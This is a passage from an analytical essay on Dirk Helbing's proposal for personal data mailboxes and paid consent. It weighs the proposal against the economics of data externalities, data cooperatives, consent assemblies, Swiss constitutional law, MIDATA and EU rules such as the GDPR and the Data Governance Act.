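$6.29 × 4 quarters = about $25 per user per year

If Meta gave its users all of this profit, the average user would receive about two dollars a month. Users in the United States and Canada could expect more, because Meta earns far more from them. But part of the profit comes from people's attention, and Meta could still sell advertisements without knowing anything about who was watching. Deals with other companies would add something, though probably not enough to matter much to anyone in a rich country. Poorer people could find even small payments hard to refuse.

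### Companies that people can't avoid

A right to refuse is worth little if refusing means losing a service people need. Heleen Janssen, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh have made this objection to personal data stores, which they think leave the large platforms' power mostly intact. The Living Library extends its criticism of consent and data ownership to such systems. A woman whose friends all use one messaging service can't move to a more trustworthy one by herself. If she uses her data mailbox to refuse the company access to her data, it can close her account.

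Helbing's best defence is that the mailbox would help competitors. A new map company could ask people for years of location records and quickly offer directions as good as Google's. That should work where the incumbent's main advantage is its data, but it wouldn't help much where people stay with a service because of its other users. In those cases, people would need a law that stops companies from demanding data they don't need to provide the service, or one that makes messaging services exchange messages with each other.

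### When one person's data reveal another's

A deeper problem with prices would remain even if no company had such power. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that people resemble each other, so a company that learns about one person also learns something about others. The paper illustrates the consequences with two users.

Suppose full information about either of two people, Anna and Ben, is worth 1 to a platform. Anna would lose 0.5 if the platform knew everything about her, and Ben would lose 2 if it knew everything about him, so Anna should sell her data and Ben shouldn't. But they are so alike that either one's data reveal 95% of what there is to know about the other. The lowest price a person will accept is the value of their privacy multiplied by the additional information their own data give away.

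If Anna sells, Ben has only 5% of his privacy left to protect, so he will accept 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Likewise, if Ben sells, Anna will accept 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The platform pays 0.125 for information worth 2. Anna and Ben together lose privacy worth 2.5, so the three parties are worse off by 0.5 in total.

Both of them consented and accepted the price, but the result is still bad. The low price does not mean that Ben cares little about privacy. If Ben had valued his privacy at less than 1, the sale would have been efficient, although the platform would still have kept most of the gain.

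Acemoglu and colleagues also show that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices and may make things worse. This is a problem for Helbing's competition for trust, which assumes that people can punish a company by withholding their data. If Ben withholds his data, the company can still learn about him by buying Anna's. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could alter Anna's data before the platform receives them, removing what they reveal about Ben. Taxes on data sales could also help in some conditions. Helbing's mailbox includes neither measure, and it has no setting to control what other people's data reveal about its owner.

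### Deciding together

Anna and Ben would do better if they bargained together. They would ask for at least 2.5 and the platform would offer at most 2, so there would be no sale. A data cooperative, an organisation that manages access to data for the members who own it, could bargain this way. But it would have to include nearly everyone whose data matter, or the platform would buy from people outside it.

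Pournaras and colleagues simulated a looser form of cooperation between digital assistants. Each assistant could choose from three sharing patterns that its owner had recorded in the Zurich experiment, one from the unpaid stage and two from the paid days. The assistants then looked for a combination that came close to a target amount of data. This restored most of the privacy that people had given up for money, with an average "privacy recovery" of 77%, and cut the cost of the data by about 11%. However, the researchers ran the calculation after the experiment, and they derived the targets from the participants' own unpaid choices, not from the needs of a real service. Much of the gain must have come from moving people back to what they had shared without pay, and nobody asked the students whether they would accept that and give up the money.

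Kyi and colleagues would go further and move many decisions from individuals to consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that have debated abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. A company or regulator would submit a written request explaining what it wants to do with people's data and what the effects might be. A data protection authority could then organise the assembly. In existing citizens' assemblies, organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and choose 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population. A consent assembly might also balance its members by their attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from companies, regulators, lawyers and campaigners before deciding.

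The assembly would decide which purposes data may be used for, rather than judging each company separately. It might rule that health apps may use location records to measure how far people walk, but must delete them after 30 days and never give them to insurers. The woman with the health app wouldn't have to read anything. The assembly could also ban a use of data for everyone, which would protect Ben from Anna's sale.

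Kyi and colleagues worked out two scenarios and had an expert on citizens' assemblies review them, but they haven't yet held a consent assembly. Governments can often reject what citizens' assemblies recommend, so a consent assembly would need legal powers that most citizens' assemblies lack. Like the mailbox, it would also have difficulty finding out whether a company had deleted its copy of the data.

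The proposal is also hard to reconcile with informational self-determination, since a hundred strangers would decide about a person's data. Kyi and colleagues would let groups with particular concerns, such as minorities who have suffered discrimination, make separate decisions, but an individual could still be outvoted. To combine the two ideas, assemblies could set limits that bind every company, and people could use their mailboxes to set stricter ones for themselves. This would work better for prohibitions than for permissions, because if an assembly allowed a use of data and Ben opted out, the platform could still learn most of what it wanted to know about him from Anna.

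## How does his demand fit Swiss and European law?

Switzerland's highest court describes the right to informational self-determination in almost the same words as Helbing. Article 13(2) of the Swiss constitution, in force since 2000, entitles everyone to protection against the misuse of their personal data. The Federal Supreme Court interprets this as people's right to decide whether, and for what purpose, others process information about them. The court's usual wording covers private parties as well as the state. On paper, this offers more protection against companies than the German right currently does.

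### How the Swiss right came about

Florent Thouvenin's *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2023) traces how the court arrived at this reading. The court first used the term in a published ruling in 1994, when an employee wanted to see a personnel file. It declared informational self-determination a fundamental right under Article 13(2) in a 2002 case about a DNA profile, and a year later it said people should decide whether and why others process information about them. Its 2012 ruling on Google Street View went further and gave individuals "mastery" over their personal data, however harmless the data. The court has since mostly dropped that word.

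Thouvenin, a law professor at the University of Zurich, objects that the court doesn't explain in any of these rulings why the right exists. To define the right, the court relied on a commentary by the constitutional lawyer Rainer Schweizer, who thought that the court had already recognised it in 1987. According to Thouvenin, the 1987 rulings don't mention it. That leaves the German census judgment as the only real argument for the right, and the German court has since narrowed the right it recognised there. Thouvenin also relies on the article's wording, which mentions only misuse. When the Swiss government proposed the article, it called data protection one aspect of privacy.

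The Swiss government and most Swiss legal scholars nevertheless share the court's view. Schweizer considered the wording of Article 13(2) a failure, because data protection is about something more fundamental than misuse. He argued that people need a right to decide to defend themselves against others who watch, control or steer them. Helbing is also concerned about steering, so this justification for the Swiss right is close to his, although Thouvenin finds it brief and one-sided.

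### Do people in Switzerland decide?

Thouvenin's second argument is that Swiss law doesn't put the right into practice. A federal authority needs a statutory basis to process personal data. The person can't refuse processing that has this basis, and the authority generally may not process the data at all without it. The person therefore gets to decide only in a few exceptional cases.

The fact that laws can restrict informational self-determination is weak evidence that no such right exists. Freedom of assembly also gives way to a proportionate law that serves a public interest, yet few people would deny that it is a right. A fundamental right requires parliament to justify each restriction. Thouvenin wants the same requirement but would derive it from the right to privacy, so as far as the state is concerned, the dispute is largely about what to call the right.

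The difference is larger for companies. A Swiss company may process personal data without permission as long as it respects certain principles, such as proportionality and keeping to a recognisable purpose. If it breaches one, it needs a justification, which can be consent or an overriding interest, even a purely commercial one. People may object to the processing, but an overriding interest can also defeat their objection.

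Thouvenin reports a survey of 45 large Swiss companies from early 2023. They checked for a justification in about 60% of their data processing, and slightly under 25% of the processing they checked rested on consent:

0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15

In the survey, people had consented to less than 15% of the processing. The companies supplied the figures themselves, and a staff telephone list may carry the same weight as a system that tracks every customer. Still, the survey is good evidence that consent is the exception, which is consistent with Helbing's complaint that people lack control over their data.

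Thouvenin's objection to the right itself is therefore more serious for Helbing. A bookseller remembers what her customers like and can afford, and nobody thinks they should control her memory. Thouvenin asks why this should change when she writes it down. He argues that communication would break down if people could forbid each other to use what they had heard. He concedes that organisations can process far more data than a person can and pass it on more easily, but he thinks the right answer is rules on transparency and security. The example works for ordinary records but not for Helbing's digital doubles, because a bookseller can't copy a customer and try a thousand offers on the copy.

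Thouvenin accepts that data processing can lead to manipulation and discrimination. But people usually can't foresee which use of their data will harm them, so a right to decide protects them poorly. He would ban private parties from discriminating based on protected characteristics, such as sex or religion, and have courts treat manipulation as a violation of personality rights or as unfair competition. These rules might not have helped the borrower in Helbing's example, because her neighbours' missed payments are not a protected characteristic.

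### Protection without consent

Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights association, has also moved away from consent, although it trusts companies much less than Thouvenin does. Its *Datenschutz-Konzept* (2025) criticises a right that leaves people to protect themselves by clicking through cookie banners and searching for the correct settings. It proposes six goals that anyone who processes data must respect. The first is protection from manipulation, which it defines as deliberate, targeted and usually hidden influence that undermines a person's self-control. The others are protection from discrimination, surveillance, stigma and harm to people's health or prospects, and protection of an open, democratic society.

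A company that respected these goals could process data without consent, but people could easily object. Social scoring and facial recognition in public spaces would be illegal even with consent. Associations could sue, and the burden of proof would shift away from the people affected. Digitale Gesellschaft argues that this would give people more informational self-determination in practice than current law does.

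The goals would be hard to apply because almost every advertiser deliberately tries to influence people, and a court would have to decide when an advertisement undermines self-control. But the court would at least examine what the company did, while under a consent rule it would check only whether the customer had agreed to it.

Digitale Gesellschaft's position is enough to support Helbing's argument from manipulation. His platform requires the Federal Supreme Court's reading, applied to companies as a rule rather than merely as a principle with many exceptions. Even then, Parliament would have to pass a law, because no constitutional right obliges a shop to send a copy of its customer records to a data mailbox.

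### MIDATA and the limits of Helbing's influence

The Swiss project most like Helbing's platform is MIDATA, a cooperative for health data. Ernst Hafen, the geneticist who co-wrote the Digital Manifesto with Helbing, helped to found MIDATA in 2015. An association had been preparing a Swiss health data cooperative since 2012, before Helbing began to campaign on personal data, so MIDATA didn't grow out of the Manifesto.

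MIDATA works somewhat like a bank. A person opens a free account and deposits copies of health data, often through an app. The cooperative encrypts the data, and only the account holder can read them. Researchers who want to use the data submit a proposal to an ethics council. If the council approves it, each account holder decides whether to take part, and can withdraw later. According to MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions*, people can also become members for a one-time payment of 40 francs, which gives them one vote each in running the cooperative.

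MIDATA differs from Helbing's plan in two large ways. People open an account by joining a particular project, and no company has to send data to that account, so it holds only a small part of what others know about them. MIDATA also pays nothing for data. It compares sharing data to donating blood, and warns that payment could attract people who don't have the illness being studied, or tempt participants to report too often or incorrectly. Researchers and companies pay the cooperative, which must spend the income on its charitable purposes.

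MIDATA has stayed small. By July 2018, some 8,100 people had registered for its pollen allergy app, about one in a thousand residents of Switzerland. Thouvenin cites MIDATA as evidence that people don't want informational self-determination, since hardly anyone uses such services. But his source is a report he co-wrote in 2017, before the allergy app had those users. People may also stay away because an account is of little use while few services connect to it, a problem the openPDS engineers had described.

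MIDATA was still active in June 2026, according to Online Info .ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, a copy of its entry in the commercial register. MIDATA's *Organization* no longer lists Hafen, its former president, among the staff and board members. One member of the ethics council used to work at ETH's chair of computational social science, Helbing's field, but this is not evidence that Helbing shaped the cooperative.

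Federal policy has a separate history. SATW's *Empfehlungen für eine bessere Nutzung personenbezogener Daten in der Schweiz* (2023) gives a participant's account of it. SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, had worked on access to good data since 2017. In May 2021 it launched a network for digital self-determination with an industry alliance, the foreign ministry and the communications office. In March 2022 the government adopted measures to promote "trustworthy data spaces", in which many organisations share data under common rules, and planned a voluntary code of conduct for those who run them.

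The academy agrees with Helbing that a few large companies profit too much from data, and that people should share in the value of data about them. But it is mainly concerned that Switzerland uses its data too little. A bus company and a hospital might join a data space because they want each other's records, and under the code they would be asked to give people more control. Helbing starts with the individual's permission, which he would make compulsory.

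Several cantons have turned to "digital integrity", the idea that a person's digital life deserves protection much as the body does. In June 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved adding it to the cantonal constitution, and Neuchâtel followed in November 2024 with more than 90%. Geneva's article includes protection against abusive data processing, a right to be forgotten and a right to live offline. The idea's best-known advocate was Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party. Helbing's view that a digital double deserves protection as part of the person is similar, but the two ideas developed in parallel. His platform does not cover the right to live offline, because a person with a data mailbox is still online. The principle has broad support among voters in both cantons, but cantons have little power over global companies because federal law governs how private firms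 process data.

### What European law already gives

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, the opposite of Switzerland's starting rule. Consent is only one of six legal bases, and a company can often rely on a contract or its own "legitimate interest" instead. People have an unconditional right to stop the use of their data for direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. This right comes close to the free opt-out that Helbing wanted for attempts at manipulation, at least when they come from advertisers.

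The GDPR also provides part of what the data mailbox would. Its right to data portability would let the woman with the health app ask her map company for her location records in a machine-readable format and have them sent to another service where technically feasible. She would have to ask each company separately, though, while Helbing wants the copies to arrive automatically. The right covers data that she provided, including what the company recorded as she used the service. It does not cover what the company inferred from that data, so she could not use it to obtain the digital double built from her records. Swiss law has had a similar right since September 2023.

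The Data Governance Act, which has applied since the same month, regulates data intermediaries. An intermediary may connect people with data users but may not use the data for its own purposes, and one that serves individuals must act in their best interest. This would answer one of the questions Helbing left open, namely who could be trusted to run the mailboxes. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* notes that the original proposal also recognised data cooperatives, which could negotiate terms for people before they consent.

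*Artificial intelligence based data curation* describes how such an intermediary might work for patients. In an app, a patient could allow public health bodies to use her records at any time, ask to be consulted about clinical trials, and refuse marketing. This is very nearly Helbing's system of permissions. Open Future's *A closer look at data intermediaries and the risk of platformization* objects that the model still depends on a central platform between people and data users, although the purpose was to reduce Europe's dependence on platforms. The law also gives intermediaries little power because nobody has to use one, and a company can keep asking its customers for consent directly.

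In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Part of the proposal would help Helbing's plan by making websites, except news media, obey automatic signals that accept or refuse tracking on a user's behalf. Makers of large browsers would have to support these signals. A digital assistant could then refuse tracking for its owner, and websites would be legally bound to comply, as they never were with Do Not Track.

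Other parts of the package would move the law away from Helbing's demand. Data intermediaries would no longer have to register, and the rules that separate them from a company's other business would loosen. Companies could more easily rely on legitimate interest to train AI systems on personal data. Information would no longer count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject that last change. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the package before it can become law.

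### Can a right based on dignity have a price?

Helbing wants people to be able to charge for the use of their data, but neither the GDPR nor Swiss law entitles them to payment. In a related case, Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram in November 2023 that they could either pay a monthly fee or accept tracking for personalised advertising. The EU's highest court had said that summer that users who refuse tracking must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national data protection authorities, concluded that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent by offering only these two options. A year later the Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law on large platforms. Meta then agreed to offer an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

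Meta charged users who refused tracking, whereas under Helbing's proposal companies would pay users who accept it. Whether a company charges €10 a month for refusing or offers a free service and pays €10 a month for consent, a user who accepts is €10 better off than one who refuses, so the pressure on someone short of money is similar. His proposal would, though, let users keep their privacy by default and at no charge. They would lose that advantage if companies could close the accounts of people who refuse.

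Some critics reject putting any price on data. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, want public policy to stop treating data as a commodity and manage them as a commons. Purtova and van Maanen (2022), in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, concluded from a review of the economic literature that governing data as an economic good can only increase data production, not achieve the other social goals its supporters promise. The Zurich experiment, in which students shared far more data once an app paid them, fits that conclusion.

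But dignity doesn't rule out payment for a limited permission. A model can sell the use of her photograph for one advertising campaign and keep the right to her own image. The difficulty is that the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must not harm them. If a patient sells a health company 30 days' use of her records for two francs and withdraws after three days, the company must stop using them. It might fairly ask for most of the two francs back, but if it could also charge a penalty, she would no longer be free to withdraw. A permission that the seller can cancel at will is worth less to the buyer, so stronger legal protection of her dignity reduces what she can expect to earn.

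People could also have a right to decide how their data is used without a right to charge for it, or the reverse. Thouvenin (2022), in *Recht auf informationelle Selbstbestimmung?!*, rejected a right to decide but would let people object to the use of their data unless they are paid. MIDATA lets people decide but refuses to pay them. Helbing could therefore drop his demand for payment without weakening the right to decide. His platform would then be much like MIDATA, except that companies would have to supply the data.
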